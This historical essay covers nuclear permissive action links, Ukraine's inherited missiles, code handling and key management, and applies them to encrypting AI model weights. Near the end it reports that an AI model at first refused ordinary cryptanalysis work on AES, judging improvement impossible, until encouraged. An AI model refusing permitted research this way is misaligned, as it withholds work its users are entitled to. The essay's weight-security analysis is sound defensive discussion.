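Ukraine became independent in 1991 with 176 long-range missiles on its territory, carrying about 1,240 warheads. Its territory also held bombers with nuclear cruise missiles, and several thousand shorter-range weapons that Ukraine sent to Russia by mid-1992. In *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, a history based on archives and interviews in several countries, Budjeryn (2022) explains that the Soviet Union had built its missile forces as a single system, with chains of command and underground cables that led directly to Moscow.

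Under agreements of December 1991, the leaders of the four republics with nuclear weapons were to decide together on any use, over a special telephone link. But launch authority belonged to President Boris Yeltsin of Russia and the marshal commanding the joint forces. According to *Interpreting the Bomb* (Sinovets and Budjeryn, 2017), Yeltsin also allegedly signed a secret decree that let him skip the consultation in an emergency. Ukraine thus had something close to possession of the missiles, but neither the ability nor the authority to fire them.

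Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, was at least as worried that Moscow might fire the missiles. He asked why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a decision made elsewhere, and wanted a "blocking button" that would let him prevent a launch from Ukrainian soil. In April 1992 the director of Khartron, a Ukrainian company that designed missile guidance systems, told him that nobody could add one to the command system without Russia's agreement. By September Kravchuk had settled for a procedure in which he would exchange codes with the general who commanded the missile army in Ukraine. Sinovets and Budjeryn found no sign that a technical barrier enforced this procedure. It would have worked only if the general chose to consult Kravchuk after receiving Moscow's order.

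### Estimates of how long the locks would hold

The shorter published estimate came from senior Russian officers, who told TIME that Ukraine would break the codes on its warheads in six months to a year. They said it was doing everything it could to break them, especially those for about 500 air-launched cruise missiles and for its gravity bombs. Russia wanted Western governments to press Ukraine to return the weapons, and a short estimate made the problem look urgent. That interest is a reason to treat the figure with caution but not to dismiss it, because the officers may also have known the locks better than anyone else.

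Sinovets and Budjeryn give a wider range, 6 to 18 months, citing two works from 1993, one by Martin DeWing at the Monterey Institute of International Studies and the other by William Kincade in *Arms Control Today*. The estimates above a year therefore come from outside analysts, who had less reason to raise an alarm but also less access to the equipment, and nobody in either group had attempted the task.

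The estimates also concern different tasks. The Russian officers were talking about deciphering codes, while the longer range is for gaining control of launches by any means. Blair, who also studied Soviet command systems, thought the easiest way would be for Ukraine to build its own guidance and blocking equipment for the SS-24, the newer of its two missile types. Ukrainian industry was unusually well placed to do this, because a factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24 and a company in Kharkiv had made control hardware for Soviet missiles, including devices that blocked unauthorised access. Few thieves would have such an advantage, but a country that hosted a data centre full of another country's encrypted models might have a comparable one if its own engineers had helped to build the machines.

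Blair called the locks on the cruise missiles "just gimmicks designed to buy time". Russia seems not to have relied on them. The National Security Archive's *Ukraine Chronology*, a US government list of events, records that in May 1993 a Russian official told the US embassy in Moscow that Russia had removed the "flight codes" from all the air-launched cruise missiles at Ukrainian bases. The entry reports only the official's statement, so it does not prove that Russia had removed the codes.

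The Russian military and the CIA allegedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in early and mid-1993. Sinovets and Budjeryn could not corroborate these reports or distinguish them from deliberate Russian efforts to spread alarm. On the available evidence, the locks apparently never faced a full attempt to defeat them, so Ukraine's failure to fire or seize control of a missile is very weak evidence of their strength.

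### What else kept Ukraine from taking control

Even if Ukraine had been able to control a launch, its missiles would have been poorly suited to deterring Russia. The SS-24 had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, too long to hit targets in European Russia. Engineers had tested the older SS-19 at about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from its Ukrainian base to Moscow, but it ran on toxic fuel and its service life was due to end in 1998. Ukraine also lacked satellites for targeting and early warning.

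Warheads need maintenance, and Ukraine could not make replacements. In mid-1993 its space agency studied the cost of building a control system for the SS-24 and plants for enriching uranium and making warheads. A former director of the agency put the total at $3 billion. The foreign ministry calculated separately that once the warheads reached the end of their lives, in five to ten years, reprocessing their nuclear material would cost $400–500 million a year. TIME reported that Ukraine was refusing to let Russian engineers carry out routine maintenance, while Kravchuk said he feared depending on Russia for that work. Both accounts may be true, since each government could use access to the missiles against the other.

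The archives contradict much of what outsiders believed at the time about Ukraine's intentions. The decree that Kravchuk issued in April 1992 claimed only "administrative" control of the strategic forces, and the centre that his defence ministry then set up was to oversee everything except command and control. TIME, however, reported little remaining doubt that Ukraine had decided to become a nuclear power. *Ukraine Special Weapons*, an overview by the Federation of American Scientists, also says that Ukraine at first announced that it would seek operational control of the strategic weapons. Russian officials answered that any interference with the command system would be a direct military threat.

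Budjeryn concludes that Ukraine claimed to own the weapons in order to get something in return for them. Its leaders wanted equal standing with Russia as heirs of the Soviet Union, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, and security guarantees. Some politicians wanted to keep the 46 SS-24s for a time as a hedge. The only prominent advocate of a lasting deterrent was Volodymyr Tolubko, a former missile general, and even he thought it would require close cooperation with Russia. In February 1993 the foreign ministry advised against keeping the weapons, chiefly because Ukraine would become an international outcast.

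This is strong evidence of the government's policy, since much of it comes from papers officials wrote for each other at the time. The later interviews deserve more caution. Kravchuk and the politician Yuriy Kostenko both said in 2017 that nobody had seriously considered taking independent control, and a former chief of the general staff recalled that the staff had never received orders to prepare for it. Yet the space agency estimated the cost of independent control in 1993, so someone had at least looked into it. Many of the relevant records in Ukraine, Russia and the United States are still secret.

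The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed on the removal of the warheads 25 months later, in January 1994. The longest estimate of the time Ukraine would have needed to gain control of them was 18 months. If the estimates were about right, a determined Ukrainian government that began work at independence could have had control before the agreement, and well before the last warheads left on 1 June 1996 (Popadiuk, *American-Ukrainian Nuclear Relations*, 1996). The locks may have discouraged Ukraine from trying, and they would have given diplomats some warning if it had. But by these estimates, the locks alone could not have kept Ukraine from gaining control for the whole period, and the result depended on its decision not to try.

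### Picking a lock and going around it

Designers of nuclear locks distinguish between picking a lock, which means finding the code, and bypassing it, which means making the weapon work without the code. Longer codes and devices that shut down after too many wrong guesses make picking harder, but they do not stop a bypass. Engineers recognised early that bypass was the more serious problem, because the first PALs were added to existing weapons and did not reach far into them. They later put the locks where an intruder would have more trouble getting at them. In 1989, Dan Caldwell and Peter Zimmerman quoted a weapons designer who compared the difficulty of a bypass to that of removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end.

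The more radical solution was a weapon that disables itself. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver, in their 1987 book *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, trace it to 1961, when scientists at the Livermore laboratory gave up on building an indestructible lock and set out to make a weapon that would become useless if anyone interfered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. The technology then went unused for years, as Stevens records, before designers built it into later generations of PAL. Too many wrong codes or an attempted bypass will disable such a weapon until it has gone back to the factory.

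Self-disabling was the answer to the last of Wiesner's four objectives, protection against seizure by an organised group or a foreign state, and some proposed enclosures for AI chips rely on the same principle. An ordinary lock has to hold until guards recover the weapon, while a self-disabling one only has to detect the attack and react before the attacker succeeds. However, a clumsy crew or a faulty sensor could also disable the weapon when its owner needed it. An encrypted file cannot count wrong guesses or react to tampering, so any self-disabling has to happen in the hardware that holds the key.

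Stein and Feaver were confident about the result, reporting the belief at the time that someone with a stolen weapon of the latest type, its drawings and the skills of a national weapons laboratory still could not detonate it without the code. Eleven years earlier, Admiral Gerald Miller had told a congressional subcommittee only that the PAL programme was meant "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation", without guaranteeing that it would stop any particular attacker.

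The two statements are compatible because Miller was describing the whole programme, which in 1976 still included plain mechanical locks, while Stein and Feaver were describing only the newest devices. Even if their claim was correct, it did not apply to the many weapons in Europe that still relied on mechanical locks in 1981. Feaver (2017) was less specific in later testimony to the Senate, saying that PALs made a weapon inert, so that anyone who stole it "would be stymied".

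Neither witness was ideally placed to judge. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (1986), the admiral recalls his years as a pilot assigned to deliver nuclear weapons, before he moved into planning. He knew the weapons firsthand, but his service had the least use for PALs. Stein and Feaver were reporting a belief, presumably that of people who had designed the locks or worked with them. Those people knew the most about the devices but also had reasons to speak well of them. The government also benefits if potential thieves think a stolen bomb is worthless. The belief may well be right, but to accept it as more than an informed opinion, one would want to know who had attacked the weapons, with what equipment and for how long. Miller repeatedly refused to give the subcommittee technical details because they were highly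 classified.

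## How nuclear codes were held, changed and lost

A thief is more likely to get the code to a nuclear lock from a safe, a message or somebody's pocket than by guessing it. A coded lock therefore depends on an organisation that creates and stores the codes, sends them to the right units, and later changes or withdraws them. The US military has described parts of this work quite openly, so outsiders can study it more easily than the locks themselves.

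### PAL categories

The U.S. Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) is a declassified list describing the types of PAL then in use. The date comes from an archive's catalogue and is probably a few years too early, because the list mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The table below combines the list with later published accounts, which differ on some code lengths.

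| Device | Code length | Valid codes per weapon | Limit on wrong tries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | One | None mentioned | Demolition charges, older artillery shells, Honest John missile |
| Category A | 4 digits (5 in some accounts) | One | None mentioned | Pershing missile |
| Category B | 4 digits | One | On later models | Aircraft bombs |
| Category C | 6 digits | Not published | Yes | Possibly just a late Category B |
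| Category D | 6 digits | Six | Yes | Lance missile, later B61 bombs, newer artillery shells |
| Category F | 12 digits | Apparently several | Yes | Newest weapons of the 1980s |

Besides the arming code, the later devices accept separate codes for disarming a weapon, testing it and changing its code, according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004), a lecture by a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance. The number of wrong tries a weapon accepts before it disables itself is not public.

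Suppose a weapon allows five guesses. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so if only one is valid, five different guesses have a 5 in 10,000 chance of finding it. For a twelve-digit code, the chance is 5 in a trillion. A Category D lock accepts six valid codes, which raises the odds slightly, and five guesses would succeed about 30 times in a million. Even a four-digit code would stop nearly everyone who had to guess, provided the weapon enforced the limit. Without a limit, someone who needed ten seconds per try could enter every four-digit code in about 28 hours.

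Code length was seldom the weak point. The panels in the Minuteman launch centres, the subject of the all-zeros dispute, used eight-digit codes, two digits longer than those of a Category D lock. But they gave no protection against a crew that already had the code in the room.

### How widely to spread the codes

Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons, wrote in 1987 that the main difficulty was deciding how widely to distribute the codes. Giving them to too many people weakens the military's control of the weapons, but if they are kept in too few places, an enemy may destroy those places and leave the survivors with working weapons that nobody can unlock. Cotter wrote that the planners gave high priority to surviving an attack. The Pentagon's communications security experts devised a scheme that let commanders distribute codes flexibly and take back control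 during or after a crisis.

Encryption makes this choice less stark. According to Bellovin, the military distributes PAL codes moderately widely but in encrypted form, and some air bases keep encrypted codes on hand. A base cannot use these codes until it receives the decryption key. The military therefore has a smaller secret to protect and deliver, but someone with the key still has to survive and get it to the base in time when a real order comes.

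In the 1980s, NATO headquarters told inquirers that units in Europe would receive PAL codes at the last minute, together with the order to fire, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Facing Up to First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1986). Paul Bracken of Yale University, who had written a classified history of the PAL programme for the Pentagon, doubted this would happen. In a crisis, commanders would want to move warheads out of storage. If the warheads left without their codes, someone would have to match each code to the right warhead later, during a war and over less familiar communications. Bracken therefore expected "a strong pressure" to release the codes along with the weapons. He also said that the American military handled the codes more casually in peacetime than NATO's public statements implied.

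Bracken knew the programme from the inside, so his opinion carries some weight, but the newsletter cites no particular lapses and its publisher opposed NATO's emphasis on readiness to use nuclear weapons. NATO could not easily have refuted him, because it had never realistically practised dispersing the warheads. Its supreme commander reportedly proposed standing plans for early dispersal in 1983, but some defence ministers objected and the proposal was dropped.

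Category D locks may have made it easier to match codes to weapons, since one code could open a whole group of them. But a single leak would then expose the whole group.

A company that runs an AI model in several data centres faces a similar choice about its decryption keys. Storing keys in every data centre keeps the service running when one site fails, but it also gives a thief more places to steal them from. The company can restrict access to its keys more than NATO could restrict access to its codes, because an outage loses the company money and customers but does not leave a country unable to retaliate.

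### The president's identification codes

Stories about presidents who lost "the nuclear codes" refer to the codes on the "Biscuit", a laminated card that the president carries to prove who he is, rather than to PAL codes. A military aide carries the "Football", a briefcase that helps to confirm the president's identity, connects him to the Pentagon's command centre and contains a simplified menu of strike options. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere* traces the briefcase to Kennedy's questions about what he should say to the war room to order a nuclear strike, and how the person who received his instructions would verify them. The briefcase has no launch button, and Bellovin notes that its codes authorise an attack and are not PAL codes.

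The evidence for the best-known loss is poor. Jimmy Carter supposedly left his card in a suit sent to the dry cleaner. Bellovin repeats this as fact, but ABC News, quoted in The Week's *Did Bill Clinton lose America's nuclear launch codes?*, called it an "old story" that nobody would confirm or deny.

Ronald Reagan's loss of his code card is better documented. When a gunman shot him in March 1981, the aide carrying the Football became separated from him before he reached the hospital. Staff there removed Reagan's clothes and possessions before surgery, and the card later turned up in a plastic hospital bag, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Independent's *Did Bill Clinton really ‘lose’ the nuclear codes as Trump claimed* reports that the FBI took the codes. Both versions could be true if agents collected the bag as evidence.

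General Hugh Shelton, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his 2010 autobiography that Bill Clinton mislaid the card with his nuclear codes for several months in 2000. To prevent such a loss, an official had to look at the codes every 30 days, and the Pentagon replaced the whole set every four months, according to Business Insider's *Bill Clinton lost the nuclear codes for months*, which retells Shelton's account. On one visit, a presidential aide told the official that Clinton had the codes but was in an important meeting. If Shelton is right, the check failed because the official accepted the aide's word instead of seeing the card. Some doubt his account. A former military aide to Clinton remembered the loss as brief, and the journalist Tom Ricks thought Shelton told the story oddly.

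Someone who found the president's card could not fire a weapon with it alone. They would have to reach the command centre and pass for the president, and would still have no enabling code. The greater danger was that a president under attack might be unable to prove his identity without the card in the few minutes available, so a genuine order would fail.

### Changing the codes in the missile silos

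Changing codes regularly limits how long a stolen one stays useful. The Air Force has published a good deal about how it changes the codes for its Minuteman missiles. According to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, those codes come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and Strategic Command, which commands the nuclear forces.

*Updating The Code For Doomsday* (Booher, 2004) follows the annual code change at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. Code controllers received the new codes over a fibre-optic link in a vault on the base and copied six types of code onto various media. Launch crews then exchanged the coded components in their consoles, while maintenance teams drove to the silos to install new components. The change made the codes safer, but a launch centre could not monitor its missiles during the exchange, so another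 centre watched them. If no centre could see a missile, the maintenance team leader at the silo was responsible for it.

Changing the codes also took a great deal of labour. F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming has 150 silos, each with its own code, and its teams changed ten codes a day. The staffing figures for the job in Post's *90 MXG completes ICU II* (2024) add up to between 72 and 86 people, including 40 guards. White's *Mission accomplished* describes similar work at Malmstrom Air Force Base, where just opening a silo could take several hours and teams could work no more than 16 hours a day, including driving.

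In 2024 the Air Force changed the codes of its whole Minuteman force remotely for the first time. Two officers in a launch centre can now do in one shift what used to take a base three weeks. Noffsinger's *20AF completes first NAF-wide Remote Code Change* reports that the new method saved about 70,000 hours of work over four months. It also avoids 1,800 hours a year of open silos, or four hours for each of the 450 sites. The upgrade programme had begun in 2004, and crews first had to visit every silo to install equipment that could accept a remote change. Code changes no longer require open silos or couriers, but the security of the codes in transit now depends more on encryption and on the equipment at both ends.

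A lapse at Minot in July 2008 shows the value of changing codes. Four members of a missile crew had just replaced the codes in their launch centre and were waiting above ground for a ride to the main base. They broke the rules by falling asleep while still responsible for a component that held the old codes. The Air Force concluded that nobody had compromised the material. AFP's *Missile crew falls asleep with nuclear code device* (2008) reports that the component was in a locked container, guards controlled access to the building, and the missiles no longer accepted the old codes. The Air Force learned of the lapse from one of the crew, so its record of such incidents probably depends a good deal on people's willingness to report their own mistakes.

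### Sandia's Code Management System

By the mid-1990s the equipment for managing PAL codes had become hard to maintain, because the government had bought different machines for different weapons and users over 30 to 40 years. Sandia began work on a replacement in 1995 and settled on its development plan in 1997. The replacement, called the Code Management System, became operational for American weapons in Europe on 30 November 2001.

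Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete* lists fourteen products, nine of them software and five hardware. The laboratory's *Labs Accomplishments 2002* counts 17 and does not explain the difference. The software had about 160,000 lines of code, excluding comments, and the engineers prepared about 570 documents and drawings. Three of the products, a simulator and two sets of teaching material, were for training. The field equipment fitted into a case the size of a small suitcase, and Sandia and its manufacturing partner delivered enough to fill fifty cases.

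The main security improvement was in recoding, the process of giving a weapon a new code. The new equipment sends the code to the weapon in encrypted form and, according to the manager in charge, never exposes it on the way, so the people who carry out the change cannot read or copy it. This works only with weapons that can handle encryption, so Sandia had to modify the B61 bombs as well as replace the equipment around them. The claim that the code is never exposed comes from the laboratory that built the system, in its own newspaper, and no published test supports it. Encrypted recoding also would not protect a code from dishonest people at the place that creates it.

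Sandia delivered the cryptographic processor, a sturdy machine resembling a large laptop, to Europe in 1997, ahead of the other components, because of concerns about the Year 2000 problem. Older computers that stored only the last two digits of a year might misread 2000 as 1900. Such an error could have disrupted the equipment that supplied the weapons' codes even if the locks inside the weapons were working.

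Sandia planned to replace the remaining equipment for all American users by the end of 2003 or early 2004, eight or nine years after the work began. It also delivered a dummy B61 bomb so that Air Force crews could practise locking and unlocking.

### The tasks of a key system

Anyone who locks a model's weights with cryptographic keys will have to do the same kinds of work.

| Task | What it requires for encrypted weights |
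|---|---|
| Issue | Create unpredictable keys and send them only to approved people or chips |
| Storage | Keep keys where thieves cannot read them and one accident cannot destroy them all |
| Recovery | Restore access after a key is lost or the chip that held it fails |
| Rotation | Replace keys on a schedule, and encrypt the weights again under the new ones |
| Revocation | Stop a person, chip or data centre from using a key it once had |
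| Training | Let staff practise, including for emergencies, without using live keys |
| Replacement | Move keys from ageing equipment to new equipment without exposing them |

Some of this work is much easier with software than it was for the missile crews, since a developer can change the keys on thousands of machines without sending anyone to visit them. But rotation protects weights less well than it protects warheads. The old codes at Minot were useless because the missiles had stopped accepting them, whereas a thief who copied the encrypted weights last year can still open that copy if he obtains last year's key today. Rotation protects only copies made afterwards, so a developer has to destroy old keys as well as retire them. Revocation has a similar limit, because a server can refuse to send a key again but cannot take back one that somebody has already copied.

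A locked model is also harder to recover than a disabled warhead, because an owner who loses the only key loses the model. Developers will therefore want a backup key, perhaps split among several holders, but a thief who cannot get into the chips may try to steal the backup instead.

### PALs and the origins of public-key cryptography

In conventional encryption, the sender and receiver share one secret key. Public-key cryptography uses two keys. Anyone may know the key that scrambles a message, but only the holder of the other key can unscramble it. The same idea makes digital signatures possible. Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle, at Stanford, received the credit for inventing public-key cryptography in the 1970s. In 1997 the British government disclosed that its own cryptographers had invented it earlier, as Peterson (2013) recounts in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action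 Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

The NSA may have invented public-key cryptography even earlier, because of PALs, though no released document confirms this. At a conference in 1993, Jim Frazer, a retired NSA cryptographer, said that Kennedy's order of June 1962 was the basis for the agency's invention of the technique in the 1960s. Gus Simmons, who had worked on nuclear command and control at Sandia, agreed, although he had said minutes earlier that he learned of the technique from a magazine column. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, also claimed that the agency had been first by about a decade, but offered no proof.

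After the conference, a colleague of Bellovin asked the Kennedy Library for the order and for Wiesner's supporting memorandum. The parts that censors released do not mention public-key cryptography. Bellovin focused on Wiesner's remark that locks would "certainly deter" unauthorised use by troops under stress. He suspects that the government wanted a way to prove afterwards who had ordered a weapon's use, which a digital signature provides. He acknowledges that this is speculation, and Wiesner may simply have meant that a lock deters soldiers who cannot open it. Bellovin also suggests that the NSA needed a way to put a key into a lock without revealing the key to the people installing it. That problem was real, since Sandia was still improving its solution in 2001, but nothing published connects it to the invention of public-key cryptography.

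Bellovin found no sign that PALs in service use public-key cryptography, and their codes of 6 or 12 digits are far too short for any known public-key system. Signatures would also be slow to send with launch orders to deeply submerged submarines. The radio signals that reach them carry about one bit a minute, so even a compact modern signature of 512 bits would take more than eight hours to arrive. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it.

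## What cryptography can guarantee in theory

An encrypted file, unlike a modern PAL, cannot limit wrong guesses, so a thief who has copied a model's weights can keep trying keys on his own computers. At a billion billion guesses a second, he could try every 12-digit code in a millionth of a second, so the key has to be much longer. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the cipher a developer would most probably choose for stored weights, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take about ten trillion years.

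### What encryption protects

Nobody has proved that AES is secure. The best-known cipher with an unconditional proof, the one-time pad, needs a random key that is as long as the data and is never reused. A developer with five terabytes of weights would have to guard a five-terabyte key instead. Proving that a short-key cipher like AES is secure against every efficient attack would settle P versus NP, a major open question in computer science. People trust AES because a great many attempts to break it have failed since NIST adopted it in 2001.

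Cryptographers have proved that if AES with a secret key behaves like a random scrambling of each 16-byte block, then the standard ways of encrypting a long file with it are secure. A thief who copies the encrypted file learns its length and practically nothing else. This is a strong guarantee for stored weights as long as the key stays secret.

Encryption stops protecting a model's weights from an attacker when the owner runs the model, because the processor has to decrypt them first. A language model produces each token by multiplying numbers that represent the text by its weights. Good encryption destroys every arithmetic relation between the weights, so the same multiplication on encrypted weights would give noise.

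An owner also cannot lock a copy that somebody else already has, because encryption produces a new, scrambled file and leaves every earlier copy unchanged. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for models that anyone can download but only permitted users can run well, describes the same loss of control over open-weight models. It also considers wrapping the model in a program that checks for the owner's signature before answering. But anyone who holds the whole program can remove the check, so even a signature that nobody can forge would not protect the model.

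### Splitting the key

If security depends on the key, the owner has to decide who holds it. A single holder can lose the key or be bribed, and if five holders have copies, a thief needs to steal only one. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among several holders so that any group of a chosen size can rebuild it, while a smaller group learns nothing about it.

The method relies on a fact from school algebra. Two points fix a straight line, and three points fix a parabola. To require three holders, the owner treats the key as a number s, picks two random numbers a and b, and forms the polynomial

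f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod p)

where "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number p that is larger than the key. Holder 1 receives f(1), holder 2 receives f(2), and so on. The key is f(0), which nobody receives. Any three holders can work out the parabola and read off its value at zero. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the formula is

s = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) (mod p)

With a key of 9, random numbers 4 and 2, and p = 17, the five shares are 15, 8, 5, 6 and 11. The first three holders compute 45 − 24 + 5 = 26 and divide by 17, which leaves a remainder of 9, the key. Two holders cannot work out the key, because for every possible key exactly one parabola passes through both of their points, so each key remains as likely as it was before they compared shares.

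This guarantee has been proved, unlike the security of AES. The proof assumes nothing about the attacker's computing power, so no faster algorithm or quantum computer can weaken the guarantee.

Donald Cotter's problem of how widely to distribute nuclear codes becomes a calculation here, provided somebody can supply the probabilities. Suppose there are five holders. A thief has a 5 per cent chance of compromising each one, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach when the owner needs the key, all independently. If any three shares are enough, the thief succeeds when he compromises three, four or five holders:

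10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The owner is locked out when at least three holders are out of reach. The probability of this is about 0.0086, using the same sum with 0.10 in place of 0.05.

| Shares required | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

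Each step down the table makes theft (a failure of "never") less likely and lockout (a failure of "always") more likely. Requiring all five holders cuts the chance of theft to one in 3.2 million, but the owner would fail to open the model about two times in five. Requiring three lowers both risks compared with trusting one person, who would have a 5 per cent chance of being compromised and a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach. A simple lock on a weapon cannot reduce both risks at once.

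The weak part of the calculation is its assumption that the holders fail independently. Five employees of one company probably use the same make of security device, answer to the same managers and work under the same courts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a single flaw that exposes all five shares. With three shares required, the chance of theft rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. With five required, it rises from one in 3.2 million to about one in 100, so the stricter rule loses nearly all of its apparent benefit. Lockouts are not independent either, because the emergency in which an owner most needs the key may also cut off several holders at once. Spreading the shares among organisations in different countries would make the failures less alike, but it would also slow down every legitimate use. The 5 per cent figure is also invented, and no fixed probability accurately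 describes a thief who picks the easiest holders and tries again after a failure.

A thief could also collect shares one at a time over several years. The holders can defend against this by jointly generating new shares of the same key and destroying the old ones, since old and new shares cannot be combined to recover the key. But splitting the key controls only the decryption of the weights. Whoever assembles the key then has all of it, and even if the holders decrypt jointly without assembling it, the result is unencrypted weights.

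### Computing without decrypting

Cryptographers have three ideas for closing that gap, and all of them work on paper.

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Adding two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum, multiplying them gives an encryption of their product, and a computer can build any calculation from those two steps. Craig Gentry described the first scheme able to do this in 2009. A data centre could then run a model whose weights it could not read. The model's answers would also be encrypted, and someone with the key would have to decrypt each one, which would put a lock on every use. A thief who took the encrypted weights and had enough computers could run the model, but he could not read its answers unless he also stole the key.

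Computing on encrypted numbers is slow. Each one contains a little random noise, which grows with every operation, especially multiplication, and the computer has to run a slow refreshing step before the noise corrupts the result. Some operations in a language model are neither additions nor multiplications, so engineers have to approximate them. In 2024, a system called THOR ran BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, on 128 encrypted tokens in about ten minutes on one graphics processor. Frontier models are thousands of times larger. THOR also encrypted only the user's text, not the model's weights, because its purpose was privacy. A lock needs encrypted weights, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one.

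In multi-party computation, several computers each hold a random-looking share of every weight and work out the answer together. A thief therefore could not take the weights from any single machine, even while the model is running. Each computer can add its own shares alone, but multiplications usually require the computers to exchange messages, and a language model performs billions of multiplications per token. PUMA, described by Ye Dong and colleagues in 2023, ran a model of seven billion parameters across three computers at about five minutes per token. At that speed, a 500-token reply would take about 42 hours, whereas an ordinary graphics processor produces dozens of tokens a second with a model of that size. Researchers have since improved on both systems, but they started from a gap of several thousandfold.

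The guarantee also fails if enough of the computers collude. In PUMA, any two of the three could rebuild the weights. Three machines in one building under one administrator would meet the protocol's mathematical requirements but protect very little, because they would have the independence problem described earlier.

Program obfuscation, the most ambitious of these ideas, would turn a program into one that does the same thing but whose workings nobody can understand. A developer could then publish a model with the signature check built in, and an attacker could not find the check to remove it. Of the three ideas, only obfuscation would protect a model running entirely on a stranger's computer, with no other party involved.

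In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that ideal obfuscation is impossible, because some programs reveal more through their code than through their behaviour, however anyone disguises them. Researchers turned to a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed in 2020 how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, one of which would fail against a large quantum computer. Cheng and colleagues prove that if such obfuscation exists for the relevant kind of model, and if nobody can forge the owner's permissions, then a model can carry a lock that an attacker can neither remove nor open without the owner's permission.

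The claim depends heavily on that "if". Published implementations of obfuscation have handled only tiny programs, so nobody has measured the overhead for a language model.

Cheng and colleagues also prove two limits. No lock of this kind is perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted questions, since enough answers determine what the model does. The second result estimates how many answers are enough. In simplified form, an attacker who trains a copy on permitted answers can bring its average error below ε with a number of answers

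N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the family of models, δ is the chance that the attempt fails and C is a constant. Halving the tolerated error requires about four times as many answers. The theorem ignores the cost of the training, and it assumes that the attacker has a family of models that includes the right one. An owner could respond by capping the number of answers, but a company that sells answers can hardly cap them very tightly.

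### The 2026 results

Except for secret sharing, which has a proof, these guarantees rest on the belief that certain problems are too hard to solve. In 2026, AI models tested several of those beliefs. The effect of a break on locked weights depends on what the broken scheme is used for. A cipher such as AES scrambles the weights themselves. Public-key encryption delivers the cipher's key to the machines that need it. Digital signatures show that an approval, or a chip's report about itself, is genuine.

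The first big result was an attack on HAWK, a candidate in a NIST competition for signature schemes that would withstand quantum computers. No product used HAWK. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from Anthropic, reports that the company's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. It remains impractical against larger keys. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) adds that a separate team attacked HAWK using a different mathematical method, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If a developer had used HAWK to sign approvals for unlocking a model, an attacker might have been able to forge approval for his own request.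 The weights would have remained encrypted until the system accepted the forged approval.

In the same post, Anthropic reported a result on AES, which bears more directly on stored weights. AES-128 scrambles each block in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version, which nobody uses in practice, by a factor of 200 to 800. The full cipher remains unbroken. Even the seven-round attack needs the owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ blocks of the attacker's choosing under one key. Five terabytes of weights come to about 2³⁸ blocks, which is too few by a factor of more than 10²⁰, and a thief would not have chosen any of them.

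Treating that margin as fixed would be a mistake, though. At first the model would not work on AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and it took a few encouraging messages to keep it going. Checking the AES result took two researchers nearly a month. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers the key. Green (2026) points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* that even a machine-checked proof of a subtler speed-up depends on someone having stated the theorem correctly.

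Mythos Preview did better against ciphers that had received less scrutiny. It found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Full LEA is also unaffected, but a developer encrypting model weights still has good reason to choose the cipher that researchers have tried hardest to break, and to use 256-bit keys. A thief can keep an encrypted file for decades and wait for a better attack. A large quantum computer would cut the search for a 128-bit key to roughly 2⁶⁴ steps, but the search for a 256-bit key would still take roughly 2¹²⁸.

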